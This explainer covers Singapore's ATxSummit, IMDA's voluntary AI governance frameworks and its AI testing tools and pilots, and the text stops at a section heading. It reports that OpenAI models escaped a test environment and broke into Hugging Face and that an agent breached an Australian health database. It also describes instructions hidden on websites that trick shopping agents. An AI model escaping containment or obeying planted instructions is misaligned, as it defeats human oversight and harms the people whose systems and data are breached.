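# Asia Tech x Singapore and its ministerial summit on AI governance

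## What Asia Tech x Singapore is and who runs it

Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) is an annual technology event in Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Informa, a London-based company that organises trade fairs, run it jointly. IMDA is the government agency that both regulates and promotes the country's information, communications and media industries. Most attendees go to the trade fair, ATxEnterprise. The Singapore government presents much of its work on AI governance at ATxSummit, a smaller, invitation-only conference held alongside the fair. This work consists of voluntary guidance for companies, software for testing AI systems, and agreements with AI firms and other governments.

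### Origins

On 25 November 2020, IMDA, the Singapore Tourism Board and Informa's technology arm signed a memorandum of intent to launch the event in the second half of 2021, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *IMDA, STB, Informa Tech Partner to Launch Flagship Tech Event for Asia* (2020). The event merged two older ones, Singapore's Smart Nation Innovation Week and Informa's ConnecTechAsia trade show. The first edition ran from 13 to 16 July 2021.

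Asia Tech x Singapore was first held in 2021, and the 2026 event was the sixth edition. The year 2022 is sometimes mistaken for the start because Singapore Tourism Board's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2022 (ATxSG 2022)* (2022) described that year's event as the "first-ever in-person edition". An Informa vice president used much the same words in IMDA's *Singapore to host largest tech event since reopening of its borders* (2022). The 2021 event was originally planned as a hybrid, and in April 2021 the partners still expected 3,000 people at the Marina Bay Sands convention centre, as they announced in IMDA's *Inaugural Asia Tech x Singapore Event Convenes Leaders across Governments and Businesses* (2021). Presumably the pandemic prevented most of the in-person part.

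AI was a minor subject at first. The four themes of the 2021 summit were trust, social good, "builders" and creative work. In 2022 the main summit covered quantum computing, the metaverse and sustainability, and AI had a separate conference, ATxAI, the next day. By 2026 all five themes concerned AI, including its use in companies, its effect on jobs and the practice of governing it.

### Two gatherings under one name

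IMDA hosts ATxSummit. In 2022 the summit drew about 2,000 guests to the Ritz-Carlton hotel. By 2025 it had moved to the Capella, a resort hotel on the island of Sentosa. IMDA expected more than 4,000 "leaders" from over 50 countries at the 2026 edition, also at the Capella, according to its PR Newswire release, *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future* (2026). The speakers on that programme included the heads of the World Bank and the OECD, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, and executives from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon. Alongside the plenary sessions, IMDA holds meetings between governments and closed-door roundtables between officials and companies. The public therefore sees mostly speeches and press releases from the organisers.

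Independent descriptions are scarcer and less flattering. Siew (2026), in *ATxSummit*, written for the Singapore technology site Techgoondu, described visitors arriving to larger-than-life posters of two "luminaries", Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He contrasted these with the news that Meta had dismissed 8,000 staff, including 100 in Singapore, hours before the event opened. He worried that the rush to test and adopt AI can happen in a bubble.

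Informa runs ATxEnterprise, a trade fair for businesses at the Singapore Expo exhibition halls. People in the trade can register for a pass without an invitation. The fair combines several long-running shows, including BroadcastAsia, CommunicAsia and SatelliteAsia. Informa has added an AI Summit, which is easy to confuse with ATxSummit but is part of the trade fair. Asia Tech x Singapore's smaller segments have changed over the years. The 2021 edition had one for start-ups and social causes and another for extra conferences. In 2026, IMDA listed a third main segment, ATxInspire.

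The tourism board counted 16,600 unique attendees in 2022, online and in person together, from 93 countries and regions. For 2026, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Key Highlights in 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 attendees and more than 750 sponsors and exhibitors, but only for ATxEnterprise, the trade fair, so the two attendance totals are not directly comparable. The trade fair's reported attendance shows no clear growth in recent years. It was over 22,000 in 2024, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxEnterprise, Asia Tech Singapore's flagship tech event, concludes with an in-person gathering* (2024), and 22,000 in 2025, according to Asia Tech x Singapore (2025). All of these figures are the organisers' own counts.

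On 8 January 2026 Informa announced that it had renewed its partnership with IMDA for three years. Under the agreement the two will continue to organise the event together, prioritise AI, space, quantum technology and next-generation connectivity, and increase "public-private collaboration" on responsible digital development. The announcement, Asia Tech x Singapore's *ATxSG Renews Strategic Partnership With IMDA to Accelerate Asia's Digital Future* (2026), contains no financial terms, including how the agency and the company split costs and income.

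### An agency with two jobs

The government created IMDA in 2016 by merging a body for information technology and telecoms with one for media. It deliberately made the new agency responsible for both developing and regulating the industry. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *MDDI consults on draft Info-communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill*, describes the result as a "single regulator and developer" for the converging sectors. The founding act makes both jobs statutory duties. Its list of functions, as quoted by Legal Wires, begins with promoting the "efficiency, competitiveness (including internationally) and development" of the industry and also includes regulating telecommunication systems and media services.

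The agency answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister, Josephine Teo, gave the opening keynote at ATxSummit in 2026. MDDI makes policy and prepares changes to the law under which IMDA works. The Singapore Tourism Board supports ATxSG because large business events bring in visitors who spend money. The board aims to triple tourism receipts from such events by 2040 and has signed a separate memorandum with Informa to that end, as it announced in *Singapore Raises the Bar for Global Business Events*.

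IMDA's double role affects how one should read the AI guidance it presents at the summit. The agency writes that guidance with the companies that will use it, so the guidance draws on knowledge of how firms actually deploy AI, and firms are more likely to follow advice they helped to shape. But IMDA also has a duty to make the industry grow, and Singapore is courting several of the companies that the agency consults. A single press release on 20 May 2026, IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), covered both new partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google and updated guidance on AI agents to which Google had contributed. This doesn't prove that the guidance is soft, but it does mean that the same agency promotes the industry and writes its guidance, without a separate body responsible only for safety.

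### Guidance before the event

Singapore had been writing AI guidance for some time before it held the summit. On 23 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, its communications minister released the Model AI Governance Framework for consultation and trial use. IMDA described it in *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) as the first in Asia to give private companies detailed guidance that they could readily put into practice. The second edition, published by the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), followed at Davos on 21 January 2020. According to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the commission is legally IMDA itself.

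Both editions are based on two principles. The first is that organisations that use AI in making decisions should ensure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair. The second is that AI should be "human-centric", meaning that its design and use should put people's interests first, including their well-being and safety. Both editions acknowledge that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and ask organisations to come as close as they can.

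Most of the text turns these principles into advice on four areas of a company's work:

- **Internal governance:** the structures and responsibilities through which an organisation manages the risks of decisions made by algorithm.
- **Human involvement:** how far a person should take part in a decision that AI makes or assists.
- **Operations management:** how to develop, choose and maintain AI models, and how to handle the data behind them.
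- **Stakeholder communication:** what to tell customers and others about the use of AI, and how to manage relations with them.

The advice on human involvement best illustrates the method. An organisation first asks how likely an automated decision is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. A wrong medical diagnosis generally does more harm than a poor product recommendation, so it calls for closer human control. In the second edition, the PDPC added other considerations, such as whether the harm is reversible and whether human review is feasible. It also clarified an intermediate arrangement, "human-over-the-loop", in which a person supervises the system.

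The framework is voluntary, and companies that adopt it must still comply with existing laws. It does not cover legal liability or the effects of AI on employment. The PDPC did not intend it for companies that merely update off-the-shelf software that happens to contain AI. Early adoption was modest. IMDA reported in *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*, which accompanied the second edition, that "over fifteen organisations" had adopted the framework or aligned with it.

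The PDPC's working definition of AI in 2020 centred on systems that produce an output or decision, such as a prediction, a recommendation or a classification, as software that scores loan applications does. Two newer kinds of system fit this definition less well. *Generative AI* produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a written request. The minister's foreword mentioned an early example, the text generator GPT-2, but the advice was not built around such systems. An *AI agent* uses tools and takes actions with little human supervision. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes such systems as capable of "autonomous planning, reasoning, and action". A person can check a loan score before acting on it, but an agent may send a payment before anyone has checked for errors. Singapore has since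 issued separate frameworks for generative AI, in 2024, and for agents, in January 2026.

### The place of the summit in national policy

The guidance is part of a wider programme that mainly aims to get AI into use. Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, launched the National AI Strategy 2.0 in December 2023 under the motto "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". In Teo (2026), *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, the minister recalled speaking about that vision at the summit three years earlier, some months before the launch. The strategy has ten "enablers", including industry, talent, computing power and data. Governance falls mainly under two others, a "trusted environment" for AI and Singapore's standing as an international "leader in thought and action".

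In his budget speech on 12 February 2026, Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs. Its members include Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and Health Minister Ong Ye Kung (Mothership, 2026). The council leads national AI "missions" in advanced manufacturing, finance, connectivity and healthcare, which together made up around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. Its task is to align research, regulation and investment promotion (Computer Weekly, 2026). The council brings together at the top of government the same roles that IMDA already combines.

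Teo used her keynote at ATxSummit on 20 May 2026 to announce an update of the strategy. She called it a "double-click" rather than a reboot, which is fair, since the ten enablers remain, with one renamed. Each has a refreshed priority, summarised in MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). Much of the new money and effort goes to adoption. One programme is to help 10,000 small and medium-sized firms over three years to move from experiments with AI to everyday use. The governance priority also aims to "enable trusted AI adoption", which the ministry plans to pursue through layered guidance, rules for particular sectors and better testing. The full text, the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, also commits the government to assessing whether the country needs a general AI law.

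ATxSummit is thus the government's main domestic venue for AI policy, though Singapore took its model frameworks of 2019, 2020 and January 2026 to Davos first. Some announcements at ATxSG overlap from year to year. The S$50 million pledged for "digital trust" in 2021 is probably the same money as the S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre in 2022. The table below draws on the dated list in Asia Tech x Singapore's *Read the news from ATxSummit*, on the tourism board for 2022, and on IMDA and Teo for 2026.

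| Edition | Dates | Main AI governance announcement | First released elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13–16 July | S$50 million over five years for digital trust capabilities | No |
| 2022 | 31 May–3 June | Digital Trust Centre, for research and training in trust technologies | No, but probably funded by the 2021 pledge |
| 2023 | Early June | AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools with companies | No |
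| 2024 | Late May | Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing generative AI | No |
| 2025 | 27–29 May | Findings from technical tests of generative AI applications in real use | No |
| 2026 | 20–22 May | Updated model framework for AI agents | **Yes:** original version at Davos, January 2026; the update was new |
| 2026 | 20–22 May | Updated Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, presented in Teo's keynote | **Yes:** by a group of researchers, 18 May 2026 |

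## Voluntary guidance and the case for binding rules

Since 2019, IMDA has extended its guidance to newer kinds of AI, and all of it remains voluntary. The agency addressed generative AI in a discussion paper in June 2023 and in a framework it launched at ATxSummit in 2024. Generative AI, which produces text and images, brings risks that hardly arise with loan-scoring software. Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, mentioned leaks of personal or sensitive data, toxic output, and "hallucinations", in which a system makes things up. By September 2026, IMDA had also published guidelines on what companies should tell people about their chatbots' abilities, limits and safeguards. MDDI (2026) described these, too, as a "voluntary baseline".

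### Advice on AI agents

Teo launched the framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The risks it addresses include unauthorised payments and data theft, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) summarises IMDA's four-part advice. Companies should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users.

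A shopping agent illustrates how a company could follow the framework. In *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, Chee (2026) reports Teo's warning that instructions hidden on a malicious website could trick such an agent into buying the wrong thing or giving away personal details. The company would first limit what the agent can access and do, perhaps with a list of approved shops and a spending limit. It would then decide which actions need a person's approval. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in May that organisations should not let an agent take "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review, so the agent would need approval for a large non-refundable purchase but not for adding items to a basket. The company would also monitor the agent and tell customers at the outset that they were dealing with one, what it could do and which data it could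 see.

Someone who has to confirm dozens of purchases a day may soon stop reading them, and their approval then no longer works as a check. IMDA suggests training employees to oversee agents effectively, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Whether training is enough is an empirical question, and IMDA can revise the framework as evidence comes in, since it treats it as a "living document" and has invited companies to send in case studies.

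IMDA published the first batch at ATxSummit on 20 May 2026, when it updated the framework with new best practices and more than ten accounts of real deployments. The contributors included the software company Workday, the Chinese technology group Tencent, the Singapore bank OCBC, and GovTech, the government's technology agency. It also released a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with advice for users.

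### The government's argument

Teo and her ministry give four reasons for this approach: existing laws already cover many AI harms, international rules will take time, the government can revise guidance as it learns from practice, and trust helps adoption. These are reasonable arguments for issuing guidance, but they less clearly justify relying on guidance alone.

The ministry relies most on existing law. When the MP Andre Low asked in October 2025 how the government would regulate agents, MDDI (2025) cited the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, along with guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal sector. MDDI (2026) made the case most fully on 7 July 2026, in an answer to another MP, Alex Yeo. It argued that employers using AI tools must still follow the rules on fair employment, and that the police can use the Online Criminal Harms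 Act against scams that rely on AI. Where the government found a gap, Parliament passed a law against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing election candidates. Laws of this kind have an advantage because they apply to the harm whatever technology caused it.

The ministry still described one law on the list, the Workplace Fairness Act, as "upcoming" in July 2026, almost nine months after citing it to Low as part of the current approach. A bigger problem is that these laws mostly suit cases in which a person or company uses AI to do something already unlawful. If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's records, nobody meant any harm, and it may be unclear whether the user, the company that deployed the agent or the developer of the model is at fault. The Straits Times' *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation*, a commentary from January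 2026, identified the underlying assumption as "AI is merely a tool". According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), the MP Tin Pei Ling attacked the same assumption in Parliament that November, arguing that agents act on people's behalf and can no longer be treated as machines that humans operate.

The ministry responds to this objection by saying that many risks from agents are "extensions of existing challenges", and that a person or organisation must remain accountable for whatever an agent does. This does not establish how careful that person or organisation has to be. Cai Yinzhou, another MP, asked in August 2026 what standard of care applies to those who deploy agents. MDDI (2026) repeated the framework's advice on oversight roles and risk management, but did not say whether a company that disregards the advice would be liable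 for any resulting damage. A court might one day treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but neither companies nor their customers can rely on that yet.

Teo told the 2026 summit that international rules will be important but "will take time to form". The ministry had made a related point in February, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Cai had asked whether IMDA would make content filters and digital watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing" and that the government would update its policies as they matured. Teo also acknowledged in her speech that Singapore's home market alone "may not warrant so much attention". She did not say so, but companies may launch their products elsewhere if a small country imposes requirements that no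 large country does.

Unsettled standards are a good reason not to prescribe a particular test or watermark, but a much weaker reason not to require simpler things, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an agent or reporting a serious incident. IMDA already recommends telling customers, so it evidently knows what a rule would require. In September 2026, the junior minister Tan Kiat How argued that countries could find common ground on incident reporting despite their different approaches to regulation (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). His argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the subject is too immature for rules. The government's best answer is probably that foreign companies develop most of the leading models, so a reporting duty in Singapore alone would catch few of the incidents that matter. This is a fair point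 about AI developers, but it is less persuasive about the banks, shops and employers that deploy agents in Singapore.

The best-supported claim is that guidance can keep up with practice. IMDA updated the agent framework less than four months after launching it, and a statute would normally take longer to change. The ministry also presents guidance as a possible first stage of regulation. It told Yeo that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset", but that they give regulators feedback for later policy. As examples, it said that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, and that the health ministry has updated its guidelines on AI in healthcare.

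But this feedback is voluntary. Companies that send IMDA a case study for publication are likely to be proud of what they have done, while those whose agents failed have good reason to keep quiet. The agency may therefore learn much more about how competent companies succeed than about how careless ones fail. Case studies are still useful, and GovTech's own trials give the government some experience that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report. But compulsory incident reports would reveal failures that more case studies would not. Parliament could impose a general duty and let IMDA revise the instructions for meeting it as often as it now revises the framework, so the law wouldn't have to fix the technical details.

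Teo told the 2025 summit that clear expectations, guardrails and competent regulators assure people that they are protected, which makes them more willing to use AI. She may well be right, but this argument about trust supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary guidance. Customers usually can't tell which companies follow voluntary guidance, and they wouldn't need to if every company had to follow it. But Teo acknowledged in the same speech that the science of AI safety "still has quite some way to go", and a compulsory test that misses the worst failures might reassure people more than it should. Voluntary tests carry the same risk, as does any guidance that a government promotes as a way to build trust.

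### What would trigger a binding rule

MPs from both the ruling party and the opposition have repeatedly asked what would make the government change its mind. They include Yeo and Cai of the People's Action Party and Low and Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party.

In May 2026, Lim asked what triggers would turn the agent framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry named none, but replied that the uses of agents and the right safeguards were still evolving, and that it would keep monitoring them with the sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

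Yeo's question in July was harder to avoid because it quoted the government's own commitment, in the update to the National AI Strategy, to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". He asked which risk factors or thresholds would decide this, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs. The ministry gave three factors: how someone deploys the technology, what kind of harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It gave no thresholds and did not answer the question about human oversight.

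The ministry referred two later questioners to its July reply to Yeo. Cai asked in August whether it would move to mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, and Cassandra Lee asked in September about compulsory disclosure for chatbots in healthcare and other sensitive areas. Patrick Tay had raised a similar question with the manpower ministry in May, asking it to consider other advanced economies' practices for AI in employment, including risk assessments, human oversight and penalties. The government was "actively monitoring trends", according to MOM's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026).

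Governments have reasons to avoid fixed thresholds. Companies may arrange their business to stay just below them, and the next serious harm may be of a kind that no threshold covers. The election law also suggests that Singapore will act without a threshold when it sees a clear danger. But the ministry's three factors are compatible with almost any decision, including never regulating. The ministry could commit to much more without naming a number, for example by listing the kinds of automated decision it considers high-risk or by setting a date for reporting whether companies follow the framework. Until it makes such a commitment, people outside government cannot tell whether it is waiting for evidence or has already decided.

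### Company partnerships at the 2026 summit

Critics of voluntary governance often suspect that companies get the rules they want. The 2026 summit is a good test of this because company deals and updated guidance came on the same day. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry under an agreement with MDDI. Google expanded its work with the government through a "National AI Partnership", and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, announced a research laboratory. In the same announcement, IMDA contrasted Singapore's practice of writing guidance alongside industry with a "top-down regulatory approach".

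Business partners and advisers overlap less than this suggests. More than 50 organisations contributed to the update, and IMDA named Amazon's cloud business, the bank DBS and the software company Salesforce among them, but not OpenAI or Nvidia. Many of the contributors use AI models without building them, and their interests differ from those of the developers. A bank that deploys an agent, for example, would presumably like the model's maker to bear more of the blame when something goes wrong. Following the advice would also burden companies, because human approval for irreversible actions costs money and slows down the automation they sell.

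Google is the more awkward case because it sells agents and has also helped write the advice on how governments should use them. It signed the partnership, contributed to the update and supplied one of the case studies. It also tested agents with IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency in a joint "sandbox", a controlled setting for experiments, which began in August 2025. The resulting white paper appeared under Google's name, and IMDA recommended it as a "practical roadmap" for governments around the world. Officials should still learn from Google, because it knows a great deal about how agents behave.

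None of this is evidence that Google or anyone else weakened the guidance. Establishing that would require knowing what each company asked for and what IMDA accepted or refused, and the announcement gives only names. Singapore chose voluntary guidance in 2019, long before these deals, so the deals can't explain the choice. But they may make it harder to reverse, because a ministry that has just welcomed a S$300 million commitment has more to lose from a rule the investor dislikes. All the contributors IMDA named were companies or government bodies, with no trade unions or consumer groups, whose members would bear much of the harm from bad automated decisions.

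### A change of tone in autumn 2026

The government's position became less comfortable in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. That month Teo said that the risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026). Her ministry was slower to change its formal position. When an MP asked on 5 August how the government was responding to the OpenAI attacks, the ministry referred to an answer from 5 May, more than two months before OpenAI's disclosure (MDDI, 2026).

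Meta and Anthropic then reported incidents of their own, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 17 September Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post. She wrote that thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and that without them neither passengers nor crew would board (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she added. Because airlines can't opt out of aviation rules, Teo came close to accepting the objection that binding rules build trust better than voluntary ones. But she kept the argument about timing, writing that the safeguards for advanced AI need more research and testing and that for now Singapore would build them alongside adoption.

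Less than a week later, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a health database there in June. On 2 October Teo posted again, in more detail. "No single safeguard will be enough," she wrote. She called for stronger cyber defences, clear limits on what AI can do, human oversight in proportion to the possible impact, and the ability to test and monitor systems. She also said AI developers' own safeguards were insufficient, partly because criminals can download openly available models and run them without those safeguards. She criticised the industry more bluntly than in her summit speech, but her post did not commit any company to do anything.

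Four days later, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). No attack by an unsupervised agent on a Singapore government agency had been reported. The next day, in Parliament, the ministry maintained that existing guidelines apply to agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Tan Kiat How described trials of agents and a review to strengthen the frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). The ministry had told Andre Low almost the same thing a year earlier, when it was also running trials and reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks. The agent framework, which is also voluntary, came out between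 the two statements, presumably as a result of the earlier review.

The government also depends on AI companies' goodwill. On 13 October the national security minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked the leading developers for more transparency and cooperation, including early warning of threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Presumably the government has to ask because no law in Singapore obliges a foreign developer to give such a warning.

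By early November 2026, no binding rule on AI agents had followed. The law firm HSF Kramer lists no AI-specific legislation in force in Singapore, and the election law covers only one narrow kind of content. On 4 November, Tin proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aim but not yet the registry. She said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether one "may eventually be needed", according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

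Lau described technical work that might constrain agents without a new law. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers, could also identify agents. MAS is developing a system with banks and AI companies to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and to keep a record for auditors. If the banks adopt it, an agent without the right authority could not make a payment through them, whether or not the company behind it follows IMDA's guidance.

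## Testing tools, trials and accredited testers

Guidance cannot show a company whether its AI system works, so the company can test the system itself or pay an outside firm to do it. An outside firm has less reason to be lenient but may be incompetent. Some countries therefore *accredit* testers: a recognised body examines the firm and vouches for its ability to do a particular kind of work. Accrediting a tester does not certify the systems it tests. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, has accredited the standards company BSI to certify companies' management of AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. This certificate covers how a company runs its AI work and does not show that any particular system is safe.

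Singapore supplies free software and guidance for self-testing, introduces companies to outside testers and has accredited some of those testers since October 2026. It does not certify AI systems. Teo (2026) said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that trust in AI agents would require testing, independent firms that attest to safety and, "eventually", standards. So far Singapore has made much more progress on testing and independent firms than on standards.

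### AI Verify

IMDA released its first testing tool, AI Verify, in May 2022. Teo announced it at Davos on 25 May, according to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI website. A week later, at ATxSG, IMDA also described the tool as launched at the "recently concluded" Davos meeting, in *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The news at ATxSG was an international pilot to improve the tool. Teo misspoke when she told the 2025 summit that it "was launched at ATx in 2022".

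AI Verify consists of a checklist and a software toolkit. The checklist covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety and accountability, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. For most of them, a company carries out "process checks" by gathering documents that show, for instance, that it assessed the risks and made someone responsible for the system. For explainability, robustness and fairness, the software also tests the model itself.

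Suppose a bank wants to test a model that scores loan applications. To test explainability, the software estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to the scores. To test robustness, it gives the model unexpected inputs and checks whether it still performs as it should. To test fairness, it compares the model's outputs with the correct answers for groups that the bank has marked as sensitive, such as men and women. The toolkit includes a decision tree to help the bank choose among the many measures of fairness. Everything runs on the bank's own computers, so the bank doesn't have to hand over its model or its customers' data. The software then produces a report that the bank can show to others.

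The bank has a lot of control over this report because it chooses the sensitive groups and the measure of fairness. For the process checks, the report records only whether the documents exist, so a thin risk assessment can get the same tick as a thorough one. The first version had no checks for security, data governance, or social and environmental well-being.

AI Verify also had no pass mark. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, IMDA set no thresholds because AI, its uses and testing methods were all changing quickly, but it planned to add some for particular contexts later. The government presented the tool as a way to check a developer's claims and said that it "does not define ethical standards" (Ministry of Communications and Information, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, 2022). Without any threshold, no system can fail AI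 Verify, and a customer who reads the report has to judge whether the numbers are good enough. A single threshold would make little sense, though, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use.

The more urgent problem was that AI Verify's software could not test generative AI, as IMDA acknowledges in *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. It could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, using tables of data or images. Singapore Airlines ran into this limit early, when it tried AI Verify on a system that finds human-resources documents to answer staff questions. The toolkit did not support the system's language model, so the airline relied on the process checks where it could, according to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. ChatGPT appeared six months after AI Verify, and many companies soon wanted to test generative AI systems.

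### Tools for language models

At ATxSG in June 2023, IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop testing tools with outside help. Seven "premier" members set its direction: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium. It also started with more than 50 general members, including Adobe, Meta, DBS and Singapore Airlines, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023). Google and Microsoft therefore help steer the development of tests for products that may run on their own models.

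In October 2023 IMDA and the foundation opened a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, in which developers, deployers and testers tried ways of evaluating language models. Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, followed on 31 May 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. In *red-teaming*, testers try to make the system misbehave and adapt their attacks as they go.

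A company can test whether its chatbot leaks data by connecting it to Moonshot, selecting the data-disclosure test and choosing how many prompts to send. A second language model grades the answers. The worked example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for this. Moonshot then rates the chatbot from A to E. This looks more like a verdict than anything in AI Verify, but an A means little if the company sent only a few prompts.

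IMDA also wrote a manual for such tests. It presented a draft at ATxSummit in 2025, received comments from more than 60 companies, and published the final version in January 2026 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The draft covered made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts, and the final version added bias in decisions. A company chooses the relevant risks and sets its own thresholds, runs the tests, and then decides whether the results are good enough. To look for bias in a hiring tool, for example, it can compare recommendations across groups, or change only an applicant's sex and see whether the recommendation changes.

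The starter kit is much more practical than the model frameworks. It recommends testing for excessive caution as well as harmful output, since a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless. It also recommends testing components, such as the filters that block bad requests, when the overall results are disappointing. But IMDA again rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own. In January 2026, IMDA was also still developing all five local benchmarks listed in the kit, which cover facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore and Southeast Asia.

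### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Much of the kit's advice came from a trial that IMDA and the foundation began in February 2025. The trial paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Some found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

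Each application had to use a language model or similar system and be in real use or intended for it. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the model. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, a tool for screening job candidates, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a scam checker. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. In twelve cases a person reviewed the output as part of the normal workflow, and only three applications used agents.

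The deployers worried most about inaccurate or unreliable answers, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and by unsafe content. To look for these problems, testers simulated unusual situations in ten cases, used data specific to the application in nine, attacked the application in seven and ran standard benchmarks in five, sometimes combining several methods. At Changi Airport, one firm attacked the chatbot that answers travellers' questions, and another simulated different kinds of customer (AI Verify Foundation, *AskMax*, 2025). The airport also wanted to know how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

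According to its *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation released its findings at ATxSummit on 29 May 2025. It advised companies to choose risks by context, to expect to build their own test data, to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and to use language models as judges only with human checks. The advice on data has the clearest support, since 13 of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or generating suitable test cases. Most testers used language models as judges, which is cheap and fast, but a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. PwC, one of the testers, warned of this risk when both models come from the same family, although PwC had not seen it happen.

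Ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms, and few used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to test for unsafe content, which is awkward for Moonshot. IMDA seems aware of the problem, as it now asks companies in the trial's successor why they did not use its tools for tests that the tools support, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025).

The tests were also small. Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote in the pilot's report that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. This is too optimistic. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of exposing the failure, 10,000 prompts will expose it at least once only about 63% of the time:

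$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. A few hundred are enough to find common faults but will usually miss rare ones, which may matter most in a hospital or a bank.

IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which would not want a government agency to hold a list of their failures. But it also means the pilot produced knowledge about how to test and almost none about how well the 17 applications worked.

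### Testing a hospital's report summariser

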